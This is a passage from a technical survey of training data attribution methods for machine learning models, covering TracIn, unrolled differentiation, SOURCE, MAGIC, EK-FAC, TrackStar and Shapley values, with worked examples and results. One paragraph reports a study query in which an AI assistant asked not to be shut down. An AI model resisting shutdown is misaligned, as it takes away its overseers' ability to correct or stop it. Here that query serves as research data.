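C gets the most credit because the starting line misses it by 2 and its x is also 2, which makes its gradient twice as large as A's. Its leave-one-out effect is zero because A and B alone would also reach a slope of 1, though in more steps. TracIn measures how far C moved the slope during training, while leave-one-out measures whether the final slope would be different without C. B gets no credit because the starting line passes through it, even though B later keeps the slope from rising to 1.2.

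The same difference matters for duplicates, since TracIn credits both copies for the changes they made, while leave-one-out scores both near zero. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn. It probably is one for explaining how a model learned something, but it is a disadvantage for predicting the effect of a deletion.

### Gradients that cancel

If training on the three points continues with the same step size, θ stays at 1, but the gradients of A and B still point in opposite directions. Each further step adds 1/6 to A's score and subtracts 1/6 from B's. After ten steps their scores are +1.83 and −1.50, although the last nine steps didn't change the model.

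Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found this kind of cancellation in neural networks. They trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles by topic. Its 102 bias parameters (constants added inside the network) changed much less during training than its roughly 21,000 other weights (0.74 against 4.37 in total). But the gradients on the biases, added up over all examples, were slightly larger than those on the other weights, because a bias gets a gradient from nearly every example.

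Leaving the biases out of TracIn made its scores more useful. Yeh and colleagues removed the examples that most supported a prediction according to TracIn, then retrained the model. Its score for the correct class fell by 0.065 on average when TracIn excluded the biases and by 0.036 when it included them.

The choice of layer also matters. To save computation, many researchers use only the last layer's gradients, which tend to be similar across examples. In the news network, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. Removing examples based on first-layer gradients lowered the score for the correct class by 0.077, compared with 0.016 for the last layer and 0.065 for all layers together, so the first layer did at least as well as the whole network.

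The first layer of a language model stores a vector, or embedding, for each word. An example's gradient in this layer is zero for every word it doesn't contain, so a TracIn score computed on this layer is a sum over the words the two texts share. The score also reflects context, because the gradient passes back through the rest of the network. For the word "not", the inner product of the gradients was 0.34 between two sentences that used it to negate something, but −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Because every text opens and closes with the same markers, the method can also connect texts that have no other words in common.

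Yeh and colleagues compared three versions on BERT models, again measuring the average change in the correct class's score after removing the top supporting examples. The word-overlap version counts shared words, giving rare words more weight, instead of comparing last-layer activations.

| Task | Last layer | Word overlap | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
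| News topics | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |

On the first two tasks, even word overlap easily beat last-layer TracIn, so a weak result for the last-layer version is little evidence about TracIn in general. All the tasks were classification tasks, though, and Yeh and colleagues caution that the problem with the last layer may not apply to models that generate text.

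### Carrying a change through later steps

TracIn adds up each example's contributions without accounting for how later steps change them. If a model is trained on A and then C, one at a time, with step size 1/4, A moves the slope from 0 to 0.5 and C moves it to 1, so TracIn credits each with 0.5. But C alone would also have moved the slope from 0 to 1, so leaving out A doesn't change the final slope. In the opposite order, the slope ends at 1.25, and leaving out A lowers it by 0.25. An example's effect therefore depends on when it appears and on what follows it.

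Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, defined SGD-influence to account for this. It is the difference between the actual run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a second run with the same starting point and batches, but without z. If the parameters differ by a small amount δ before a step, they differ by about (I − ηH)δ after it, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Using z at step t of a run with T steps therefore changes the final parameters by about

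−(η_t/b)(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})∇ℓ(z, θ_t).

Along a direction of high curvature, each factor can be well below 1, so later steps undo an early change. The change persists along a flat direction and grows along one with negative curvature. TracIn in effect replaces every factor with the identity matrix, and uses the query's gradient at step t instead of at the end of training.

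The table continues the full-batch run on the three points and gives the scores for A, B and C in that order.

| Steps | TracIn | Derivative through the run | Actual effect of including the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.33, 0, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50, −0.17, 0.67 | 0.17, −0.17, 0 | 0.22, −0.17, 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.83, −1.50, 0.67 | 0.17, −0.17, 0 | 0.20, −0.20, 0.02 |

After two steps, the derivative already equals the influence function. It still differs from C's actual effect of 0.44, because removing C entirely makes the loss flatter and slows the training on A and B. The difference almost disappears by the tenth step.

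Hara and colleagues start from the query's gradient at the end of training and work backwards through the training steps, computing one Hessian-vector product per step. One pass scores every training example for that query, but it requires the parameters from every step. Storing them for 10,000 steps would take 40 terabytes for a model with a billion four-byte parameters.

They tested the method on sets of 200 training examples by rerunning SGD without each one, and measured how well its estimates agreed with the results using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For small neural networks, tau was 0.75 on census records, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on digits, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions.

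Hara and colleagues also tried saving only the last epoch (the final pass through the data). On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this version found harmful images about as well as the full one. But in the main test, they retrained without those images only in the last of 20 epochs, so the result provides little evidence about the images' effect earlier in training.

### SOURCE: dividing the run into segments

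In 2024, the largest model on which anyone had done exact unrolling had about 300,000 parameters, according to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, the example's gradient along a direction with curvature σ gets multiplied by

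(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

Each later segment then multiplies the result by its own value of exp(−ηKσ), which is how much of the change survives.

This formula connects TracIn to influence functions. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the multiplier is almost 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as in an undamped influence function. For a curvature of 0.001 it is 9.95, close to TracIn's ηK = 10 and far below the undamped influence function's 1,000, because a short run can't move far along a flat direction. Damping an influence function by 1/(ηK) has a similar effect, so SOURCE with one segment is roughly an influence function whose damping is set by the length of training instead of by the analyst.

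Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions, or three times as much with a variant that averages the parameters within each segment. They tested models with up to 120 million parameters on regression, image, text classification and language modelling tasks. With one trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and representation similarity. With ten models, it still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

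SOURCE had the clearest advantage in settings where influence functions are least justified. For networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, SOURCE did best, and TracIn beat influence functions. SOURCE also did best at estimating how the first dataset affected the final model when networks were trained on one dataset and then another. In these settings, SOURCE scores from one model usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models. However, every method's correlation dropped sharply when only one training example was removed.

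### MAGIC: differentiating the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative of the final output with respect to every example's weight, without SOURCE's approximations. It works backwards through training using REPLAY, an algorithm that stores only a few of the model's past states and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, REPLAY stores on the order of log T states and takes about T + T log T steps. One query takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one A100 for a small CIFAR-10 network. The calculation can include Adam's internal state as well as the parameters.

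MAGIC fixes the random seed and batch order, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out. When a random 1% of the training data was removed, it had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, where existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with small added matrices, it scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the actual losses, which the LDS doesn't measure.

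These scores are not comparable with SOURCE's. Bae and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds, while MAGIC's evaluation fixes the seeds, which eliminates the noise that limits most LDS results. Part of MAGIC's lead over TRAK also comes from predicting a specific model, since TRAK aims to predict an average over training runs. Still, near-perfect prediction for a specific model is a major advance, because people often want to explain the particular model they have.

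MAGIC's accuracy declines as removals get larger, for the same reason that the derivative missed C's effect after two steps. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial steps of ordinary training often make the rest of training smooth enough, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those initial steps.

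The bigger obstacle is the number of queries, since each needs its own pass. Explaining 10,000 predictions separately would take as much compute as training the model 30,000 to 50,000 times. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute by running REPLAY on weighted mixtures of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. For 500 CIFAR-10 queries, their best LDS was 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 for 500 separate passes. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters, the corresponding scores were 0.39 and 0.55, compared with 0.995 for separate passes.

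Chen and colleagues also found that attribution can be poor even when the overall error is small. One version of their method recovered the full table of CIFAR-10 scores with a relative error of only 0.16 from 100 passes, but its LDS was 0.34. The error measure gives most weight to queries with large scores, while the LDS counts all queries equally.

The limit doesn't matter when there is only one quantity to explain. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, where a system learns from recorded demonstrations. *GUILD* needs only the effect of each demonstration on one measure of performance.

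### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured three separate sources of error in SGD-influence-style estimates: a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure, approximations in the calculation, and numerical effects such as rounding. For their benchmark, they removed an example from one update and then repeated the rest of the run unchanged.

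The largest mismatch was the optimiser. The formula assumes plain SGD, but most modern models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. It keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to set a separate step size for every parameter. One example can therefore affect the size of many later steps. Pruthi and colleagues had already noted that TracIn's derivation would change with other optimisers, though they expected the checkpoint formula to stay the same. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's averages and compared both with the measured effects:

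| Model | Learning rate | Spearman correlation, SGD formula | Spearman correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
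| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but it didn't always make the scores reliable. For the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, the correlation was six times higher with the correction but still only 0.09.

Most of the remaining error came from treating the change in the parameters as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. On MNIST, the corrected scores ranked examples in the last few batches almost perfectly at every learning rate, but were much less accurate for early batches. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on MNIST networks.

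One way to choose training data is to look only K training steps ahead. On MNIST, the best K was 5 with a learning rate of 0.01, 10 with 0.001 and 25 with 0.0001. In four settings, choosing data during training with a short horizon matched or beat choosing it with scores from a complete run. In-Run Data Shapley, a Shapley-value method, also scores examples during training.

In online reinforcement learning, attribution almost has to be limited to a short stretch of training, because changing one update changes what the agent does next and therefore the data it later trains on. Replaying the recorded batches would miss that effect. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore attributes each checkpoint only to the experience the agent has just gathered. Like TracIn, it compares gradients, using the agent's choice of action or its expected reward as the query.

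## Attribution at the scale of language models

Differentiating through a training run takes several times as long as the run itself, and researchers who study large language models rarely have the compute for even one extra run. Most have gone back to comparing gradients at the end of training, as influence functions and TRAK do, and have looked for ways to reduce the computation.

An 8-billion-parameter model has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. A gradient is only as large as the model, but attribution needs one for every training document. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) put one gradient of such a model at 16 gigabytes in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. The gradients for the 365 million passages of C4, a collection of web text, would take up almost six million terabytes. Recomputing them for each query would require another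 pass through the training data, which often costs more than $1 million.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks the Hessian. Martens and Grosse proposed it in 2015 for optimisation, and a 2018 refinement, EK-FAC, corrects its eigenvalues. Both approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix. EK-FAC takes five steps:

1. Treat the layers separately. If gradients in different layers are uncorrelated, the matrix consists of one block per layer, with zeros everywhere else.
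2. Split each gradient in two. A layer multiplies its input activations a by a matrix of weights. For one token, the gradient on those weights is the outer product of a and s, where s is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs.
3. Average the two parts separately. The exact block is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. K-FAC assumes that a and s vary independently and uses A ⊗ S instead, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ.
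4. Correct the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are products of the eigenvectors of A and S. EK-FAC keeps these directions, but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along its direction.
5. Invert. To multiply a vector by the inverse, rotate it into these directions, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus the damping term λ, and rotate it back.

Computing s requires the loss on tokens sampled from the model's predictions, because using the actual next tokens gives a different matrix.

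A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, whereas A and S together have 285 million. EK-FAC also stores 67 million corrected eigenvalues, which brings the total to about five times the number of weights in the layer.

A layer with a single weight illustrates the correction. Suppose half the inputs have a = 1 and s² = 1, and the other half have a = 2 and s² = 0 because the model puts all its probability on one answer. The exact curvature is the average of a²s², which is 0.5. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, while EK-FAC averages a²s² directly and gets 0.5. With more weights, EK-FAC is only approximate because it still uses K-FAC's directions. In the three-point regression, even K-FAC is exact because squared loss has the same curvature at every output. There, S is 1, A is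 2 and their product is the true Hessian.

### The first large application

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Before then, the largest models studied with influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and they measured influence on the log-probability of the completion.

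A text's gradient on a layer is a sum over its tokens, and the terms are correlated. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as though the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the full sums. They covered only the transformer's multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

Even with EK-FAC, Grosse et al. (2023) still had to compute a gradient for each training sequence they searched. They first tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences with the most weighted word overlap with the query. This was quick, but it would miss any text that influenced the model without sharing the query's wording, so they also searched unfiltered samples. A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so they could compute it once, compare it with dozens of stored query gradients and discard it. Compressing each query gradient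 to a rank-32 matrix per layer let them keep hundreds in memory and hardly changed the scores. Most searches covered at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data.

Grosse and colleagues validated the scores by comparing them with the PBRF, the response of the finished model to a small change in one example's weight. They did this for small regression and image networks and for the language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than plain inner products of gradients. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster over several queries because it reuses the same fit for each one. They did not run this comparison on larger language models, so the findings about the largest model, which is 64 times the size, assume that the approximation still holds. They also leave open how well the PBRF describes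 real training.

### How influence spreads over the data

The influence scores were very unequal. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law.

Even the most influential 1% of ten million sequences amounts to 100,000 texts. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. For eight queries put to the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. Typical answers therefore seem to depend on many texts, some far more than others.

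Grosse and colleagues looked for answers copied from a single document and found none, apart from famous quotations. To check that the method could detect copying, they ran six queries containing well-known passages, and the top sequences always contained the passage. Even so, the top match for Tolstoy's line about happy families scored only 0.009, perhaps because the model predicted the line so well that the low-loss penalty applied.

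### Abstraction and model size

The kind of text that ranked highest changed with model size. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely and doesn't want its crew to leave, and the second showed a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the smallest model's top sequences was a legal text about the clips that hold an elevator car, while one of the largest model's calculated average numbers of friends. The change was smaller for simple factual queries, since even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

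These comparisons rely on reading the top few sequences. Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, and they don't know whether those were errors or real effects. Crowdworkers found most of the top sequences relevant. As a more objective test, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two English queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those queries. This influence was close to zero for the smallest model and grew with model size.

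The four models had only been pretrained, but many of the queries came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores therefore estimate which texts make a pretrained model more likely to produce such an answer, and they can't explain why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues think the results support the view that the assistant was imitating stories and articles about AI when it played a hostile machine. They consider the results only weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan might come from many texts that each have too little influence to rank highly.

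The scores also depend on which layers are included. On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, but restricting the calculation to the middle third tended to bring up the most abstract matches. The upper and lower thirds favoured passages with shared wording. Using only the last layer would therefore miss many of the abstract matches found in the largest model.

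### Sensitivity to word order

For a query stating that the first President of the United States was George Washington, the most influential training sequences nearly always mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this pattern with invented facts, which the model couldn't already know. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences that put the office first had high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that put the name first had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference. Their remaining influence came from the name alone, so the model had apparently learned nothing from them about the relation between the name and the office.

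Translation showed the same effect. A text that gave English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order of each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, not much above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer represents the preceding text in its lower layers and predicts the next token in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name would then change how the model represents his name in the input, without making it more likely to predict his name. This is plausible, but the experiment measured influence scores and didn't train a model on the reversed sentences. Longer training might connect the two directions in ways that a linear approximation around the final parameters can't capture.

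### Storing compressed gradients

Grosse and colleagues had to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. Random projection makes gradients small enough to store, but an ordinary projection matrix from 8 billion parameters to 4,000 dimensions would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, splits the gradient into activations a and output gradients s, as K-FAC does. It projects each to fewer dimensions with a small matrix, then multiplies the results, so it never computes the full gradient. The small matrices take up about one gigabyte. The projected gradients are also small enough to compute their curvature directly, without assuming that a and s are independent.

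Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on two image classifiers and GPT-2, using up to 1,800 retrained models. They measured the linear datamodeling score and the effect of removing the top-ranked examples. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than TRAK, gradient inner products and representational similarity, though they did not test TRAK on GPT-2.

They then scored a billion tokens of web text for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On one A100, LoGra scored up to 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC. This speedup of almost 6,500 times excludes the time LoGra takes to compute and store its gradients, which is about 59 hours at the reported rates. After that, 256 queries take less than two hours. EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours for the same 256 queries, but only about 177 for four. LoGra therefore saves the most time when there are many queries,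 though Grosse and colleagues' way of batching them would presumably narrow the gap. LoGra's stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, compared with 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC's curvature.

The top-ranked texts often shared a topic or style with the model's output. For an answer about a product for manipulating dreams, LoGra returned an article on inducing lucid dreams. For Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model, the top texts were sometimes unrelated to the output. Choe and colleagues had to assume that Llama's training data included most of this web text, so LoGra may have attributed some of the model's output to documents it was not trained on.

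Open-source libraries for this work now include LogIX, which came out of the LoGra project; Kronfluence, which implements K-FAC and EK-FAC; and Bergson, which can store either full or projected gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares these three with its own library, which chooses the more efficient of two exact ways to store each gradient: keeping a and s for every token, or multiplying them out into a full matrix. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, keeping a and s takes less space for texts shorter than about 3,277 tokens. But comparing two texts in that form means comparing every token in one with every token in the other, so the full matrix can be faster for many comparisons.

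On four H200 GPUs, dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest of the other libraries, and it ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Each timing run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Searching the whole training set of a very large model would take much more computation.

### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched everything that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. They trained the model themselves on the 160 billion tokens of C4, going through the data twice. Their method, TrackStar, turns every passage and every query into a short vector:

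1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all parameters except the word embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training. This stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.
3. Project the result to 65,536 numbers, using small matrices on either side as LoGra does.
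4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of the average products between entries of these vectors. R mixes averages over the training passages with averages over the queries, which plays down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of the question.
5. Scale the vector to length 1.

A passage's score is the inner product of its vector and the query's vector. The vectors for all of C4 took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage. In the three-point regression, TrackStar gives the same scores as RelatIF.

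The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country that a college is in. Chang and colleagues measured whether the retrieved passages stated the fact using the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). This is the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so a perfect method gets 1. They also used a "tail-patch" test, which trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and records the change in the probability of the right answer, and they averaged this change over the top ten passages.

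They ran both tests on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then on C4. The comparison included BM25 and Gecko, a text-embedding model from Google.

| Method | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: MRR | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
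| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. TrackStar's passages had more than twice as much effect on the model as BM25's. They also had more effect than the sentences known to state the fact, so finding evidence for an answer is a different task from finding the text that makes the model more likely to give it.

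The tail-patch test measures the effect that one more training step on a passage would have now, which may differ from the effect the passage had during training. A step on a sentence stating a fact has little effect if the model already gets the fact right. In Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia results, TrackStar's passages had 2.2 times the effect of the fact-stating sentences for facts the model got right, but only 1.3 times for facts it got wrong. Part of TrackStar's advantage therefore seems to come from facts the model has already learned.

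Scaling the vectors to length 1 mattered most. In a simpler version of the method, it raised the MRR on Wikipedia from 0.064 to 0.266 and the change in probability from 0.35% to 0.65%. The second gain is surprising because one would expect passages with long gradients to change the model more. Chang and colleagues conclude that the scaling mainly removes noise. Without it, the C4 search often returned long, irrelevant passages.

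TRAK's results show that small tests can overstate how well a method works. When Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distractors per query, as earlier studies had done, its MRR was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. They think this is largely because TRAK lacks the scaling and uses one average probability for a whole text, where a language model needs one per token.

Many of TrackStar's top passages in C4 supported the answer without stating the fact asked about. Some mentioned only the right answer, which may make the model more likely to give that answer to any similar question. When the question was which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the top passages were about other people called Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Other passages were unrelated to the question, such as one about a comics podcast when the question was which city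 Cadillac was founded in.

TrackStar also found more passages that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer. Larger models may rely more on direct statements of a fact. If so, the gap between the two tasks would continue to shrink, though it was still wide at 8 billion parameters.

### Reasoning and factual recall

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models solve simple mathematical problems by recalling the answers. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored five million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line and solving linear equations.

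If a model draws on general methods, a document that helps with one slope problem should help with others. The scores mostly fitted this, since across the five million documents they were positively correlated for many pairs of queries that needed the same type of reasoning, but not for most pairs of factual queries. Shared wording doesn't seem to explain the correlation, because it was mostly absent for control queries that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Some of it did seem to come from how the models laid out their steps.

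The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual queries with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the reasoning queries. The top documents for slope problems often explained the method instead. For the larger model, a formula or a piece of code for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope queries. Posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the data overall. Code was also overrepresented at the bottom, among the documents that made the answers less likely, so it doesn't follow that more code is better.

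Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to how much information the completion contained. They think this suggests that reasoning draws on a broader range of text. But for the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the positive influence on reasoning queries than on factual ones, which suggests the opposite. They say this difference may be noise.

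The five million documents are only a sample, so the models might still rely on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, in documents that didn't reach the top 500. The low-loss penalty weakens this argument, because a model could have memorised "7 − 4 = 3" early in pretraining and still show almost no influence from documents containing it.

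In a separate test, Ruis and colleagues removed documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the documents with the highest influence scores lowered its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension significantly more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. This shows that the scores can identify fine-tuning data that affects accuracy. The evidence about pretraining comes only from the rankings, because retraining the models without the top-ranked documents was too expensive.

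## Shapley values: dividing a model's performance among its data

If a dataset contains two copies of an example, leave-one-out gives each a score near zero, even if removing both would change the model a lot. Even without exact copies, other examples in a large dataset can partly replace almost any given one, so leave-one-out may give nearly every example a score near zero.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging an example's effect over training sets of every size, including small ones that contain no substitute for it.

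### Attribution decay

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published evidence in *Nature Communications* that image generators can reach the point where no single source matters. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. According to MIT's release about the work, *When AI art has no author* (2026), they avoided retraining by building each generator as an ensemble of smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove a training image, they switched off every model that had trained on it and generated the picture again with the rest.

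The removal is exact because no remaining component was trained on the image. However, the switched-off components were also trained on other images, so part of any change in the picture may come from losing the influence of those images.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets ranging from 256 to more than 160,000 images. By standard measures, the pictures these generated were about as good as those from conventional diffusion models trained on the same data. For each picture, they removed each source in turn, generated the picture again, and measured the distance from the original to the most different result. This distance, the counterfactual radius, is the most that removing any one source could change the picture. It shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. With enough data, they could often remove any single image, or every image by one artist, without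 changing the picture. They call this attribution decay.

The radius still shrank when Dai and Gifford removed a fixed fraction of the dataset, so the decay doesn't occur only because each removal takes a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. It also appeared when they retrained 1,282 separate models at small scale, so the ensembles didn't cause it. Nobody yet knows whether large language models show the same decay.

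MIT says the connection between a picture and its training data has disappeared, but the experiments support this only for one source at a time. Dai himself points out in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) that removing every artwork would leave no model. Leave-one-out scores can't show that the sources matter jointly even if none matters alone.

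Suppose a training set contains k copies of an example, and any one of them is enough to raise a model's accuracy from 0 to 1. With two or more copies, every copy's leave-one-out score is zero. If we instead add the copies one at a time in random order, the first one produces the entire increase in accuracy. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k. The individual values shrink as k grows, but their sum remains 1.

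### The formula

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint reward and have to divide it. Here the players are training examples, and the reward v(S), called the utility, is the measured performance of a model trained on the subset S. With n examples, the Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum covers every subset S without i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets that have the same size as S. The formula averages the example's marginal contributions within each size, then gives all n sizes equal weight. Averaging over all orders of arrival gives the same result.

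The three-point regression has six orders. The utility is the prediction at x = 1, and a model with no data again predicts 0.

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| B, A, C | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| C, A, B | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1 |
| C, B, A | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Average | 0.933 | −0.267 | 0.333 |

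The averages sum to 1, the full model's prediction. C's leave-one-out effect is zero, but C gets a third of the total because it raises the prediction by 1 whenever it arrives first. Like the datamodel weights, these scores depend on the prediction without data. If that prediction were 1, the scores would be 0.6, −0.6 and 0.

### Do the axioms suit data?

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other way of assigning scores satisfies four axioms:

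- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full dataset, minus the utility of having no data.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: an example that never makes a difference to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if a utility is the sum of two others, each example's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The null-player axiom is hard to dispute, but it rarely applies. For example, C is not a null player, because adding it to several smaller training sets changes the model's prediction.

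Symmetry and efficiency together reward copying, because symmetry gives identical examples equal credit and efficiency fixes the total to be divided. If two people each contribute a copy of the one example that a model needs, each gets half the credit. If one of them submits it twice, that person gets two thirds. Treating each contributor as a single player removes this incentive, provided that nobody can register under two names.

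Linearity is useful for accuracy and average loss, because the scores for a whole test set are then the averages of the scores for its examples. It is less helpful for perplexity, a common measure for language models, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss and not itself an average over test examples.

Efficiency matters for dividing a fixed sum of money. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that most machine learning uses don't need it, because the utility often has no direct link to money and finding bad examples requires only a ranking. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change that ranking. Dropping efficiency leaves a class of scores called semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions with weights that depend only on subset size.

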